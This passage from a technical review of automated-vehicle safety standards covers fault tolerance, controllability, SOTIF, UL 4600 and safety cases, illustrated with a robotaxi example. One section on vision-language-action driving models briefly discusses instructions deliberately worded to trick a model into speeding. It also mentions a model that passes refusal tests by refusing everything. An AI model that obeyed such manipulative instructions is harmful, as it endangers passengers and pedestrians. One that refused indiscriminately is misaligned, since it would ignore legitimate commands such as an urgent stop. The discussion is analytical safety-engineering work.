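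*Centralization potential of automotive E/E architectures* (2024) explains the standard's "fault tolerant time interval", the time between a fault and the hazardous event it would cause. The system must detect the fault and reach a safe state within that time. Suppose a steering fault makes the taxi drift sideways at 1 metre per second towards a cyclist 0.7 metres away. The interval is 0.7 seconds. If detection takes 0.2 seconds, the backup has half a second to take over and stop the drift, which is too little time for a distracted driver to respond to a warning.

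The backup must then work long enough to finish the manoeuvre. If the taxi brakes gently from 50 km/h, at 2 metres per second squared, it stops in about 7 seconds and 48 metres. *Safety Analysis for Vehicle Guidance Systems with Dynamic Fault Trees* (2019) uses ten seconds as an example of how long a system should keep its core function after a fault. A truck on a motorway without a hard shoulder might need several minutes to reach an exit.

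Becker and colleagues describe the redundancy a vehicle needs to keep driving after a fault. Two computers can detect a fault by comparing their results, but cannot determine which of them is wrong. That is enough for a system that only has to switch off. To keep driving, the vehicle needs either three computers, so that two can outvote the faulty one, or two that can each detect their own faults and shut down. After the first fault, the vehicle may be unable to tolerate a second, so it should restrict its driving or stop.

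The same reasoning applies to everything the computers depend on. *Architecting Safe Automated Driving with Legacy Platforms* (2020) concludes that no single fault anywhere may prevent the vehicle from reaching its minimal risk condition. In a design exercise with this aim, *ATRIUM* (2020) required some basic vision, braking and steering to remain available after any single fault, including a loss of power or a broken communication link. The backup can work differently from the original. For example, if the steering motor fails, the taxi can turn by braking harder on one side. Using both cameras and laser sensors makes a single cause less likely to disable both, but the software then has to compare two very different pictures of the road.

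Duplicating every part is expensive and often unnecessary. According to *From Safety-Driven Redundancy to Value-Driven Architecture* (2026), designers should first decide what the vehicle must do after a fault. If the taxi only has to stop in its lane on a 50 km/h street, a simple backup computer, a short-range sensor and a second braking channel may be enough. If the company wants the taxi to carry its passenger on to the destination, the taxi needs something close to a second complete system.

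A stopped vehicle can still be in danger, so *Teleoperation Operational Design Domain based on Minimal Risk Maneuver Capability* (2026) follows earlier work by Stolte and colleagues in distinguishing a minimal risk condition from a safe state. Becker and colleagues list stopping in the lane with hazard lights on as an option when all the redundant parts have failed. The safety case therefore needs a claim that the taxi stops and another about where it stops and what may hit it there.

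### Controllability without a driver

The braking example changes the controllability rating from C1 to C3, but engineers disagree about what that rating means when there is no driver. Helen Monkhouse, a functional-safety engineer, wrote in the University of York's *Controllability in a highly automated driving context* (2020) that automotive safety practice relies on a driver being in control and responsible for safety. Shinde, Hajieghrary and colleagues, several of whom work for the driverless-truck developer Torc Robotics, argue in *Re-imagining ISO 26262 in the Age of Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) that the rating cannot apply directly to a driverless vehicle, because it measures the driver's chance of avoiding harm.

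Their argument is a little overstated. They quote the definition as covering the reactions of "the driver", but FAME's *Controllability* (2025), a glossary entry that cites the 2018 edition, refers to "the persons involved", who may include passengers and people near the vehicle, such as a pedestrian who jumps out of the way. The rating is therefore still defined, but a developer can rarely rely on a toddler or a sleeping passenger to react.

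The common approach is to rate every hazard C3. Becker and colleagues did so for vehicles that drive themselves without relying on a person, after finding no clear guidance in the standard. This is cautious and easy to audit, but it ignores differences in how easily other drivers can avoid a collision. If a fault makes the taxi brake suddenly, a driver behind has a better chance of avoiding the taxi when its brake lights work than when they have failed too. Rating every hazard C3 also raises the grade required of many existing parts, and with it their cost.

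Parts that someone else has already rated may also escape reassessment. Koopman, Kane and Black (2019) warn in *The Implicit Controllability Pitfall for autonomous system safety* that the ratings of an ordinary car's parts depend on unstated assumptions about what its driver will do. The driver presses harder when the brakes lose power assistance, keeps the car straight after a tyre bursts, and steers by starlight when the headlights go out. A company that adds its own driving system takes over all these tasks, but may not know what they are if the manufacturer keeps its analysis private. Koopman and colleagues recommend obtaining or reconstructing the assumptions. If the company can't, it should analyse the vehicle's possible malfunctions itself and treat every defect reported in similar cars as one that could occur in its own. The manufacturer's ASIL B certificate for the taxi company's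 booster is accurate, but only for a car with a human driver.

Shinde and colleagues propose keeping the controllability scale and supplying new evidence for it. "Transferability" measures how reliably the vehicle hands over to its fallback and reaches a minimal risk condition in time. It runs from T0, seamless and fully redundant, to T3, where no fallback is available or achievable. "Predictability", rated from P0 to P3, measures whether other people can tell what the vehicle is about to do before they have to act, such as before a pedestrian steps off the kerb. The developer assesses how closely the vehicle's movement matches what people expect, how clearly it shows what it will do next, whether its signals match its movement, and how often it brakes or swerves for no visible reason. The worst of these four results sets the predictability class.

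The combined rating is C = min(3, T + p), where p is 0 for P0 and P1, 1 for P2 and 2 for P3. If the taxi's fallback is good but not seamless (T1) and pedestrians misread the taxi at certain crossings (P2), the combined rating is C2. With S3 and E4, that would give ASIL C, one grade below the ASIL D that a blanket C3 would give.

It is less clear whether the lower grade may be used. Shinde and colleagues say that their rating supplements the standard one and must not relax the ASIL, yet they also enter it in the controllability column, where a lower number produces a lower grade. They do forbid counting the same fallback twice. In the braking example, the company adds a second braking channel because loss of braking is an ASIL D hazard. If it could then use that channel to lower the hazard to ASIL B, it would no longer have a reason to build the channel to a high standard.

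The proposal is more useful as a way of testing claims about the fallback. It requires the developer to compare the fallback's intended performance with its performance in tests under particular conditions. For example, a taxi with a fallback that is perfect on paper may have nowhere to pull over on a street full of parked cars. However, showing with 95 per cent confidence that the fallback works at least 99.9 per cent of the time would take about 3,000 relevant trials without a failure. Shinde and colleagues also concede that nobody has calibrated the proposal's thresholds or compared its formula with data on real hazardous events.

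### Why learned software fits poorly

ISO 26262 assumes that engineers can specify what a component should do, divide the task into smaller pieces and check each piece against its specification. This works for a brake controller but works badly for a neural network trained on millions of images to recognise pedestrians, because nobody can fully specify what a pedestrian looks like. Salay and colleagues point out that the training images take the place of the specification and are always incomplete. Engineers can still catch some mistakes with partial rules, for example that a pedestrian is less than nine feet tall.

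Many of the software techniques also make sense only for code that people write. For example, one rule forbids using the same variable name for different things, which helps reviewers find errors but has no counterpart in a trained network. Salay and colleagues found that about 40 per cent of the 34 techniques for individual software units did not apply to learned components. Others, such as deliberately injecting faults, still applied, and some needed adapting. The count is from 2017 and covers the standard's first edition, so the share may have changed.

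They recommended stating the purpose of each technique so that developers could find an equivalent for learned software. They also recommended using several different networks to catch one another's mistakes, and advised against encouraging end-to-end models, which have no stable internal units to examine because retraining can rearrange the model completely. Chen and colleagues accept that a safety case for an end-to-end model cannot rest on standards alone. ISO/PAS 8800, a specification published in 2024, adapts the standard's requirements to AI components.

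Faults are also harder to define in learned software. Under ISO 26262, a malfunction is a failure or behavior the designers did not intend. The developers of a pedestrian detector know that it will miss some people. If it misses one child in 10,000, no component has broken, and the developers may have expected that rate.

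## Hazards that arise without a fault

ISO 21448, the companion standard to ISO 26262, covers harm that occurs although nothing has broken, such as when a detector misses a child. ISO (2022) defines the standard's subject, the "safety of the intended functionality" (SOTIF), as the absence of unreasonable risk from functional insufficiencies. These insufficiencies may be in the specification, such as the omission of an uncommon road sign, or in performance, such as a camera's limited range.

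The standard applies to systems that use complex sensors and software to perceive their surroundings, from driver assistance to full automation. It is not meant for functions that engineers already have trusted ways of checking, such as airbags. ISO (2026) lists a second edition, which was a working draft in July 2026.

### Where a fault ends and an insufficiency begins

ISO 26262 covers departures from the intended function, on the assumption that the function itself is safe. ISO acknowledges that functional insufficiencies could count as systematic faults, but treats them separately because they need different measures. A programmer can fix a coding error by making the code match the specification, but to fix an insufficiency, developers have to change the specification, the sensor or the conditions in which the vehicle drives.

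Suppose an autonomous taxi drives west on a winter afternoon and the low sun washes out its camera image. If the camera still meets its specification, the sun has exposed a performance insufficiency. If the image chip has degraded and can no longer handle contrasts it could when new, the camera has a fault. The image may be equally white in both cases, so engineers may have to bench-test the camera to tell which it was. The causes can also combine, since slight wear may matter only in low sun.

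A type of pedestrian missing from the training data is harder to classify. Koopman and Widen (2024), in *Redefining Safety for Autonomous Vehicles*, describe a detector trained on too few people in yellow clothing. It might not recognise a construction worker in yellow as someone directing traffic, or even as a person. This is an insufficiency, because the detector does what its training made it do. If the developers had collected thousands of suitable images but a faulty script had deleted them before training, the problem would look like a systematic fault, although the finished detector would be identical. In either case, the company has to discover the gap, add the missing images, retrain the detector and test it again.

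The most awkward hazards come from behaviour that is usually safe. A driverless taxi that stops because it is unsure what to do lowers the risk of a crash, but if it stops in front of an ambulance, a patient several streets away may die. Koopman and Widen report that San Francisco's fire department had counted 74 incidents of interference by driverless taxis, although nobody had definitively shown that any of them harmed a person. They argue that the standards' definitions mainly cover crashes and fit such cases poorly, so they propose adding fixed limits on behaviour. For example, a taxi would have to leave the travel lanes whenever a fire truck with its lights and siren on is nearby, even if the taxi's software detects no risk of a collision.

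In a letter of 8 July 2026 to developers of driverless systems, the US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA, 2026) described a pattern of vehicles driving into active emergency scenes, blocking ambulances and firefighters, and failing to respond to flashing lights, flares, smoke, fire and traffic cones. The regulator called the inability to detect and respond to such situations "a functional insufficiency" and said that emergency scenes are not rare "edge cases". It told developers to present their solutions at meetings it would schedule by the end of the month.

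Fischer (2026) points out in *Green Lights and Red Flags*, an analysis for the law firm Holland & Knight, that the letter is not a binding rule, names no company and sets no performance standard. A bill introduced in Congress by the end of July would require NHTSA to set such a standard within two years. Even without one, the letter makes it hard for a developer to claim that nobody could have foreseen the problem. A city taxi's safety case is now obviously incomplete if it contains no claim about emergency scenes.

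### From triggering condition to harm

A triggering condition is a specific condition in a scenario that activates an insufficiency. In ISO's example, an automatic emergency braking system on a highway mistakes a road sign for a vehicle and brakes. The triggering condition is whatever made the sign look like a vehicle, and the insufficiency is the limited accuracy of the system's perception. The braking is the "hazardous behaviour". It leads to harm only in some situations, such as when a driver following closely cannot stop in time.

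A vehicle can also behave hazardously by doing nothing. Putze, Westhofen and colleagues (2023), in *On Quantification for SOTIF Validation of Automated Driving Systems*, describe an automated vehicle following a truck with sheets of ice on its roof. The vehicle's sensors can barely detect the ice, so the vehicle does not drop back. If the ice then falls and the developers have specified a poor evasive manoeuvre, that specification is a second insufficiency.

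Putze and colleagues also found that the standard never defines "hazardous behaviour", although its definitions of hazard, triggering condition and functional insufficiency all depend on the term. They propose defining it as behaviour that can lead to a hazard, and defining a hazard as a potential source of harm. Without such a definition, two engineers could both follow the standard and still disagree about whether the taxi's stop in front of the ambulance is hazardous behaviour.

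### How the work proceeds

Betschinske, Schrimpf and colleagues (2025), in *Towards more efficient quantitative safety validation of residual risk*, summarise the standard's activities. Applied to the taxi in low sun, they run roughly as follows:

1. The developers specify what the taxi should do and how its design achieves this.
2. They identify hazardous behaviours and set aside any whose hazards are all harmless or generally controllable. For the rest, they set acceptance criteria.
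3. They search for insufficiencies and triggering conditions. On one westbound street, they find that low sun cuts the distance at which the taxi detects a child from 12 metres to 8.
4. They change the function. The taxi needs 9.5 metres to stop from 25 km/h, so they limit it to 20 km/h when it faces a low sun, which shortens the stop to 6.6 metres. They then return to the first step, because the change may create new hazards, such as a driver behind who does not expect the taxi to slow down.
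5. They plan and carry out tests, covering both the scenarios they have listed and those they have not.
6. They argue that the remaining risk is acceptable, recommend release, and monitor the taxis in service.

The standard sorts scenarios into four areas by whether the developers know about them and whether they cause hazardous behaviour. The examples describe the taxi before the developers add the speed limit for low sun.

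| | Not hazardous | Hazardous |
|---|---|---|
| **Known** | Area 1: an adult crosses in daylight | Area 2: a child crosses with the low sun behind |
| **Unknown** | Area 4: a stilt walker whom nobody thought of, but whom the taxi would avoid | Area 3: a worker in yellow whom the detector would ignore |

The aim is to shrink areas 2 and 3. When a test driver comes across the worker in yellow, the scenario moves from area 3 to area 2. When the developers retrain the detector and show that it now works, the scenario moves to area 1. Emergency scenes belong in area 2 for any developer who has read NHTSA's letter.

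However, *Statistical Modelling of Driving Scenarios in Road Traffic using Fleet Data* (Reichenbächer, Hipp and Bringmann, 2024) stresses that the size of an area represents the number of scenarios in it. The risk also depends on how often each scenario occurs and how bad the harm would be. A company could fix 90 of 100 known hazardous scenarios and still have most of the risk if the other ten happen every day.

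Reichenbächer and colleagues also point out that developers who rely on a dangerous situation being rare must consider whether it tends to coincide with the triggering condition. Suppose low sun dazzles the taxi during 2 per cent of its driving time, and children are crossing during 5 per cent. If the two were independent, they would coincide 0.1 per cent of the time. But if half of the low-sun driving happens in winter while children are crossing on their way home from school, they coincide 1 per cent of the time, ten times as often.

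### Can anyone argue about unknown scenarios?

The standard requires developers to show, with sufficient confidence, that the risk from unknown hazardous scenarios meets the acceptance criteria. This is hard to show because developers cannot analyse a scenario they have not thought of. According to *Is Scenario Generation Ready for SOTIF?* (2023), the standard suggests 16 methods of evaluating the remaining risk but does not specify how many hazardous scenarios to expect or how probable they are.

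One reply is that a company can count surprises without listing them in advance. Betschinske and colleagues set out the standard's formula for the distance a vehicle must drive without a single hazardous event:

distance = −ln(α) / A

Here A is the highest acceptable rate of events per kilometre, and α is the accepted chance of passing a system whose rate is higher than A. If A is one event in 10 million kilometres and α is 5 per cent, the vehicle must drive about 30 million kilometres without an event. In this version of the test, a single event means failure, and the company cannot make up for it by driving further. The result also depends on a constant rate of events and on test routes that represent the roads where the vehicle will work, so 30 million kilometres in Arizona would provide little evidence about unknown scenarios in a Norwegian winter.

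The standard also allows a company to split the rate into how often a triggering condition occurs and how often the system then fails. If someone steps in front of the taxi once every 100 kilometres, the same limit allows one failure in 100,000 such encounters. Engineers may be able to collect such encounters faster from recordings than by driving, but they have to show that the recordings resemble the conditions the taxi will meet. Betschinske and colleagues assessed ten ways of reducing the driving and found none that could fully replace tests on real roads.

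Another response is to put an explicit limit on whatever the analysis has missed. *The missing link* (2021), which sets out a safety case for perception, includes a separate claim for dangerous errors that fit none of the listed patterns. An NHTSA catalogue of pre-crash scenarios covers 99.4 per cent of reported light-vehicle crashes, so the limit could be based on the remaining 0.6 per cent. This makes the gap visible to an assessor, but the number depends on the assumption that automated vehicles crash in the same situations as human drivers. That assumption is doubtful, because an automated vehicle may fail to detect a worker because of yellow clothing, an error a human driver is unlikely to make.

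Koopman and Widen raise the more serious difficulty that hazards may have a "heavy tail" of very many kinds that each occur very rarely. Suppose there are 10,000 kinds of dangerous surprise, and each occurs once in 100 million kilometres. Together they cause one dangerous event every 10,000 kilometres. A test fleet that drives 10 million kilometres will meet about 950 of these kinds. Even if the engineers fix all 950 perfectly, the fleet will still have a dangerous event about every 11,000 kilometres.

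The counting argument still holds despite the heavy tail, because the measured rate includes rare surprises in their natural proportions. But if that rate is not yet low enough, the heavy tail makes it doubtful that developers can reach it by finding and fixing scenarios one at a time. Koopman and Widen object that ISO 21448 still assumes the developer will achieve acceptable risk by the first release. UL 4600 allows more uncertainty at launch but requires the company to measure performance in service and keep improving the vehicle.

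Developers can also design the vehicle to cope with things it does not recognise. For example, a taxi that avoids every solid object does not need to recognise a worker in yellow. This helps with only some surprises, because a vehicle may also misjudge what an object means. Koopman and Widen point out that it may treat the yellow tape around an emergency scene as harmless plastic. They cite an incident in which driverless taxis dragged such tape and fallen power lines along a street.

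### What developers have to show about a learned component

In 2021, the University of York published AMLAS (Assurance of Machine Learning for use in Autonomous Systems), a method that supplies an argument pattern for each stage of developing a learned component. The stages cover the component's role in the system, its safety requirements, data, training, verification and deployment.

For the taxi's pedestrian detector, the developers would start from the requirement that the system must begin braking within half a second. They would turn this into requirements they can test on images, such as how far away, how consistently and in what range of light the detector must find a pedestrian.

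The developers would then have to justify the data as relevant, complete, accurate and balanced. Images from a camera on a lorry may be irrelevant because the viewpoint differs. A collection without night images is incomplete. Labels that put a pedestrian a metre from the true position are inaccurate, and a collection with a million adults and 40 wheelchair users is unbalanced. AMLAS does not set a minimum number of wheelchair users, so the developers have to justify one. For training, they explain their choice of model and check it against their own test data. Verification uses separate data that they have not seen, since they might otherwise tune the model to pass.

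ISO/PAS 8800 covers many of the same topics for road vehicles. According to *Uncertainty Evaluation to Support Safety of the Intended Functionality Analysis* (Patel and Jung, 2026), it requires developers to identify when an AI component meets its safety requirements for only some of the inputs it may receive, and to report this to the people building the larger system. If the taxi's detector works in drizzle but not in heavy rain, the vehicle team can then slow the taxi down or keep it in the depot when the rain is heavy.

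Patel and Jung tested whether a result from one condition holds in another. They used neural networks that detect cars with lidar, a sensor that measures distance with laser light, on two public collections of driving data. Each network rejected detections whose uncertainty was above a cut-off. Patel and Jung set the cut-off so that, on average, no more than a chosen share of the accepted detections were wrong. They then applied the same cut-off when moving from near to far objects, from clear weather to rain, and from one collection to the other.

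With every frame counted as a separate observation, the detectors exceeded some of the limits at far distance, in rain and on the other collection. Some cut-offs stayed within the limit under these changed conditions, but only by rejecting most of the correct detections, so the vehicle would have ignored most of the cars the detector had found. A common measure of how well the uncertainty score separates correct from incorrect detections did not fall in rain, so a developer who checked only that measure would have missed the problem.

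The frame count exaggerates the evidence, however, because successive frames show nearly the same cars. A developer can easily mistake thousands of frames for thousands of independent tests. When Patel and Jung counted whole recordings instead, neither collection had enough to show that a detector met any limit, and no move produced a definite failure. Their experiment therefore gives reason to worry about rain but does not establish a failure rate.

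### When one model does all the driving

AMLAS and ISO/PAS 8800 are easiest to apply to a component with a defined job. An end-to-end model may contain no separate pedestrian detector to which the developers can assign 0.2 of the taxi's half-second. The developers can still state requirements for the whole vehicle and look for triggering conditions in its behaviour. But if the vehicle brakes late for a child, they may not be able to tell whether the model failed to see the child or misjudged where the child was going, so they may not know which other scenarios the same weakness affects.

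Japan's paper of 2 October 2026 for the UN working group on automated driving, summarised by GlobalAutoRegs, describes the benefits and risks of end-to-end systems. These systems can respond flexibly to traffic and cost less to deploy because they depend less on detailed maps. But outsiders can see little of how the model reaches a decision, engineers may struggle to reproduce its behaviour, and investigators may be unable to find the root cause of an accident. Before the group considers amending the rules, Japan wants it to discuss whether these systems need their own requirements.

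Later that month the Netherlands suggested regulating the organisation instead, through an "AI management system" that covers data, model development, verification, changes and monitoring. According to GlobalAutoRegs's summary, one advantage is that authorities would not have to re-approve updated models. That would suit software that changes often, but the management system supports only a process argument. Such an argument is weakest for end-to-end models, because retraining can change any of their behaviour.

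Some newer models also take instructions in ordinary language. A vision-language-action (VLA) model receives camera images and text, and produces driving actions with a written explanation. A passenger might tell such a model to reverse while a pedestrian is standing behind the car. In *Safety Case Patterns for VLA-based driving systems*, Yu, Ishikawa and colleagues (2026) built a partial safety case for one VLA model, SimLingo. The first argument pattern supports the claim that the system rejects dangerous instructions, and the second supports the claim that it accepts safe ones. Both patterns divide the claim by situation, such as being at an intersection, overtaking or reversing, because an instruction to overtake may be safe on an empty road but deadly before a blind bend.

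Yu and colleagues used the hazard analysis from ISO 26262 to find the dangerous instructions, and added a list of "safe events", in which following the instruction leads to a good outcome. The second pattern guards against a model that passes every refusal test by refusing everything. On a real road, that model might also ignore a passenger who shouts at it to stop.

ISO 21448 treats foreseeable misuse, such as a passenger's careless instruction, as a possible triggering condition. An instruction deliberately worded to trick the model into speeding probably falls outside the standard, which excludes deliberate actions that clearly violate the intended use. Both instructions might use the same words and cause the same manoeuvre, so a developer would be unwise to protect against only the careless one.

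The main claim in the SimLingo safety case is that the system is "sufficiently safe to use", but the stated context is the CARLA simulator, with a camera as the sensor and pedestrians who move at random. Yu and colleagues leave ambiguous and hostile instructions to future work. The patterns are a useful list of what a developer would have to prove, but they provide no evidence yet that such a model can distinguish safe instructions from dangerous ones on a real street.

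## UL 4600 and the place of other standards in the safety case

ISO 26262 and ISO 21448 each help the taxi company with one branch of its argument, while UL 4600 helps an assessor judge the whole argument. "We're not standardizing the product," Koopman, the lead technical contributor to UL 4600, told Mobility Engineering. "We're standardizing the safety case." The standard sets requirements for the safety case and leaves the vehicle's design to the developer.

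UL 4600 grew out of an event at UL in April 2018, a month after an Uber test vehicle killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona. A panel of 31 experts approved the first edition, which UL published on 1 April 2020. The second edition followed in March 2022 and revised the rules on hazards, sensors and assessment. UL had also begun a separate standard for driverless trucks, but UL Standards & Engagement's *Second Edition of UL 4600 Published* explains that the panel found too little difference between trucks and cars to justify one. Instead, the third edition added examples about trucks in March 2023. It is 291 pages long and is still current.

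### What the case has to address

UL 4600 applies to vehicles that drive without human supervision. UL (2023) calls the thing under assessment the "item", which includes everything that materially affects the vehicle's safety. For the taxi company, the item includes the map, the route-planning server and the depot's camera checks as well as the taxi. The developer also cannot assume that the vehicle's surroundings will be orderly. UL's examples include a farm field with cows and hay bales that serves as an overflow car park, and a burning building where injured people call driverless taxis to take them to hospital.

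Each clause of UL 4600 states a requirement and then lists relevant topics, called "prompt elements", which are graded as mandatory, required, highly recommended or recommended. Koopman describes the result as a list of "Did you think of that?" questions, which cover even lightning striking a moving vehicle and black tyre treads lying on fresh black asphalt. The developer has to consider the topics but need not build a vehicle that copes with all of them. Often the simplest answer is to exclude a condition from the operational design domain (ODD).

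An exclusion then needs its own argument. The taxi company has excluded snow, but unforecast snow may still fall while its taxis are on the road. Suppose this happens on two days a year, with 100 taxis out each time, and every taxi stops in its lane, making 200 stops a year. If one such stop in 10,000 leads to a serious collision from behind, the fleet will have one about every 50 years. The company needs weather records to support the figure of two days a year and data on stopped vehicles to support the collision rate. UL's example of snow follows the same reasoning. In another example, a developer that excludes unpaved roads must still deal with a paved road that has lost its markings during resurfacing but remains open to traffic.

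UL 4600 requires few specific documents. UL's *Standard for Evaluation of Autonomous Products* (2020) gives one example, the hazard log, which is a running record of the hazards the developer has found and what it has done about each. The developer may use any reasonable method to find hazards. The standard also requires a security plan but leaves most of the plan's contents to other standards. *Waymo's Safety Methodologies and Safety Readiness Determinations* (2020) calls UL 4600 "explicitly non-prescriptive" about the overall design process.

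Some clauses do specify minimum evidence. *A Review of Testing Object-Based Environment Perception for Safe Automated Driving* (2021) describes one from the draft the panel voted on. A developer who claims that the vehicle perceives its surroundings acceptably well must report how often it misses real objects and how often it detects objects that do not exist. Both rates matter because a detector that reported pedestrians everywhere would have no misses but would make the taxi brake constantly. The clause lets the developer add other measurements and sets no limit on either rate.

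### Who checks it, and what it leaves open

The developer's engineers carry out a self-assessment, and an independent assessor then reviews the case. According to *Frequently Asked Questions for the ANSI/UL 4600 safety standard*, an unofficial guide by a member of the voting panel, the engineers judge the technical substance, while the assessor mainly audits whether the case is complete and traceable. The assessor may be an employee of the developer, although Koopman recommends an outside firm. The guide dates from 2021, before the second edition revised the rules on assessment, but the third edition still relies on both self-assessment and independent assessment.

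A weakness of this division of work is that the independent assessor, who knows less about the pedestrian detector than the people who built it, may confirm that every claim leads to a test report without noticing that the test was too easy. The public also learns little. The assessor's report states how far the developer has met the standard's requirements but omits the contents of the case. UL issues no certificate, and the developer need not announce that it conforms. ULSE, which publishes the standard, notes that companies may use it only as guidance and that both Waymo and Aurora refer to it in their safety-case documents.

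UL 4600 sets no pass/fail criteria for safety and no acceptable level of risk. It defines "safe" as having an acceptable risk "as defined by the *safety case*". As Koopman and Widen point out, this makes whoever writes the case responsible for deciding what "safe" means. A taxi company that aims to match human drivers' rate of serious crashes could conform, and so could one that aims for half that rate.

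Human supervision is the other large omission from UL 4600. Suppose a taxi that should never hand over control suddenly tells a passenger to drive, with three seconds' warning. The standard covers the mistaken handover but not whether three seconds is enough. Similarly, for remote driving, it covers whether the taxi responds properly to an operator's commands but not whether the operator can drive it safely from a screen. It also leaves seat belts, crash protection and battery fires to other rules.

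### "It conforms, so it is safe"

UL 4600 allows developers to use conformance to ISO 26262, ISO 21448 and other standards in the safety case, but does not require it. Developers can also use different functional-safety standards for different parts. For example, a taxi's brakes might come with evidence under ISO 26262, and its wheelchair ramp with evidence under the general standard IEC 61508. A developer who uses neither has to find other evidence that addresses the same safety issues, which would usually be more work.

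Conformance can support a claim, but people sometimes treat it as if it settled the matter. The argument from "it conforms" to "it is safe" needs three premises:

1. The standard covers every hazard that matters for this system.
2. Its measures are enough to control those hazards in this system.
3. The company applied the measures properly.

ISO 26262 and ISO 21448 each cover only one kind of hazard. UL 4600 is much broader, but UL describes its requirements as "necessary, but possibly not sufficient" and expects developers to add to its lists. New hazards, such as a new kind of delivery robot on city streets, also appear after a standard is published. *What's Missing From Computer-Based System Safety?* (Koopman, 2025) questions the usual definition of a safety case because it refers to "a given operating environment", whereas real environments change and nobody can define them completely.

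Measures that suffice for one system may also be inadequate for another, as with the taxi's ASIL B brake booster once there is no driver. Even ASIL D, the strictest grade, limits the failures of each function separately, so the total risk to passengers also depends on how many functions there are. Suppose the taxi has 30 safety functions that each just meet the ASIL D hardware target of 10 dangerous failures per billion hours, for a total of 300. A fleet of 1,000 taxis that each run for 5,000 hours a year would then have a dangerous failure about every eight months. That may be too many, even though every function conforms. UL 4600 highly recommends adding up the risks across the whole item, which would reveal the problem.

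Proper application is the easiest premise to check, but a certificate alone does not prove it. The certificate might cover version 3.1 of a camera's software when the taxi runs version 3.4. An engineer might have copied the hazard analysis from an earlier car and changed the name. To find such errors, an assessor has to read samples of the analysis, compare version numbers and talk to the people who did the work.

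Modest doubts about each premise add up. If an assessor is 90 per cent confident of each of the three premises, and the doubts are unrelated, the assessor should be only about 73 per cent confident that all three hold, which is far too low for a vehicle carrying passengers.

Conformance works better as support for narrower claims. The company could claim that random faults in its booster cause a dangerous loss of braking fewer than 10 times per billion hours, and cite the ISO 26262 hardware analysis, redone to assume there is no driver. An assessor can check that claim and see what it leaves out. The choice of standard may also affect when a company writes its safety argument. Loba and colleagues criticise the habit of leaving it until last. They cite Hobbs and others, who observe that developers could interpret ISO 26262 as putting the argument last, but UL 4600 as basing the whole development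 on the safety case. Loba and colleagues add that ISO 26262 allows developers to revisit earlier work, so the problem is partly how companies use the standard.

### ISO/TS 5083 as a framework

In April 2025, ISO published ISO/TS 5083, a technical specification on how to achieve and demonstrate the safety of an automated driving system throughout its life. It covers level 3 systems, which drive themselves but need a person ready to take over, and level 4 systems, which need nobody to take over within their ODD. It applies to cars, trucks and buses but not motorcycles. It replaced ISO/TR 4804, a technical report from 2020, and added objectives and requirements.

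Following the specification, the taxi company would first define what the taxi does and where, then choose its criteria for acceptable risk and derive safety requirements from them. It would then design the system, verify that the design meets the requirements, validate the taxi as a whole, and monitor it in service. ISO provides example solutions, including one that computes collision rates.

Some requirements fall on people and things outside the driving system. A robotaxi may be able to stop near a fire, but firefighters then need to know how to move it. ISO's examples include instructions for first responders and the organisation of a robotaxi service. An ordinary fault analysis of the vehicle's electronics would probably not identify either requirement.

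One clause of ISO/TS 5083 explains how to classify and apply other standards, and an annex lists them. The specification has no "normative references", meaning other documents that a user must follow to conform. A company can therefore take its fault analysis from ISO 26262 and its search for triggering conditions from ISO 21448, and use ISO/TS 5083 to see where each belongs.

In *Developing Safety Case for Automated Driving following UL 4600 & ISO 5083*, Mudunuri, Almasri and Fan (2026) argue that ISO 26262 and ISO 21448 are insufficient for highly automated vehicles. They argue that two newer documents supply what is missing, with UL 4600 providing the structure of claims and evidence and ISO/TS 5083 the design and testing process. The combination is sensible, but several branches of the taxi company's case still lack full support.

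| Branch of the case | Main support from standards | What the company must add |
|---|---|---|
| Parts that fail | ISO 26262 | Hazard ratings that assume no driver |
| Limits of sensors and software | ISO 21448, with ISO/PAS 8800 for AI components | Tests that represent the district's streets |
| Maintenance, updates and operation | UL 4600 and ISO/TS 5083 | Proof that staff follow the procedures |
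| Physical tampering | UL 4600 | Tests with covered or damaged sensors |
| Hacking | Only general requirements in UL 4600 and an outline in ISO/TS 5083 | A detailed security analysis |
| How much total risk is acceptable | None sets the limit | A justified limit, unless the law sets one |
| Whether the fleet stays within that limit | None can show this | Results from tests and from service |

ISO/TS 5083 will also take time to have much effect. It exempts every system already in operation or under development when ISO published it, including the driverless taxis then on the road. By December 2025, about seven months after publication, ISO had marked it for revision.

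### Deriving the structure from requirements

A developer still has to decide which of these documents to follow and where each belongs in the argument. Loba and colleagues observe in *Toward a Harmonized Approach* that the industry has no agreed list of standards for automated vehicles, and that new ones appear often and sometimes compete. They also note that UL 4600 provides criteria for judging an argument but no method for constructing one. They try to provide that method with their ten requirements.

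They took eight of the requirements from published work. The argument must show how the developer has reduced risk and, separately, why anyone should trust that reasoning. It must also separate product from process and standards from law, and cover every identified hazard, the whole life of the system, and the organisation's safety culture. The last two requirements come from the researchers' experience with outside assessors. One is an introduction that explains the system and the company's vocabulary to a newcomer. The other is a "soundness argument", which sets out what the company did to find weaknesses in its own case, such as independent reviews and a search for defeaters.

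Loba and colleagues put adherence to standards and laws beneath the process argument, where it supports the claim that the company works in a suitable way. The claim that the taxi poses no unreasonable risk belongs to the product argument and needs evidence about the taxi itself. That evidence must meet "global" criteria for the fleet's overall performance, such as injuries per million kilometres, and scenario-based criteria for particular situations, such as the child behind the parked van. For each criterion, the company must justify the threshold and show that the taxi meets it and continues to do so.

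Under this structure, a company cannot rely on certificates to make the product argument. But the separation is imperfect because ISO 26262 hardware analysis produces failure rates that describe the product. Loba and colleagues accept that the arguments about conformance and risk should overlap.

They also want every decision about the process to be traceable to the requirement behind it. When ISO publishes the third edition of ISO 26262, the taxi company could then find the procedures that depend on the changed clauses without rereading its whole case. Engineers must first translate legal requirements into something they can design and test, which is difficult because courts have so far rarely ruled on what the clauses mean for automated vehicles. The law may also make a voluntary standard compulsory.

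Loba and colleagues developed the structure in a driverless-truck project that included the manufacturer MAN. They describe its main principles but do not publish the full argument or compare it with arguments built in other ways, so it is unclear whether their method leads to fewer mistakes. The method does make disagreements easier to locate, because a critic who objects to a branch can look up the requirement behind it and dispute that.

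### The case for prescriptive rules

A strong argument against goal-based standards is that they make it hard to compare products. A city choosing between two robotaxi companies would struggle to compare their safety cases, even if both were published. If both companies' cars had to take the same test, such as stopping for a child-sized dummy at a set speed in the dark, the city could compare the results directly. Car buyers already compare crash-test ratings this way. Nat Beuse, who worked on the US five-star ratings before leading safety at Uber ATG, told Mobility Engineering that there is "always that initial appeal" in getting a stamp, but that a robust safety case is a continuing process.

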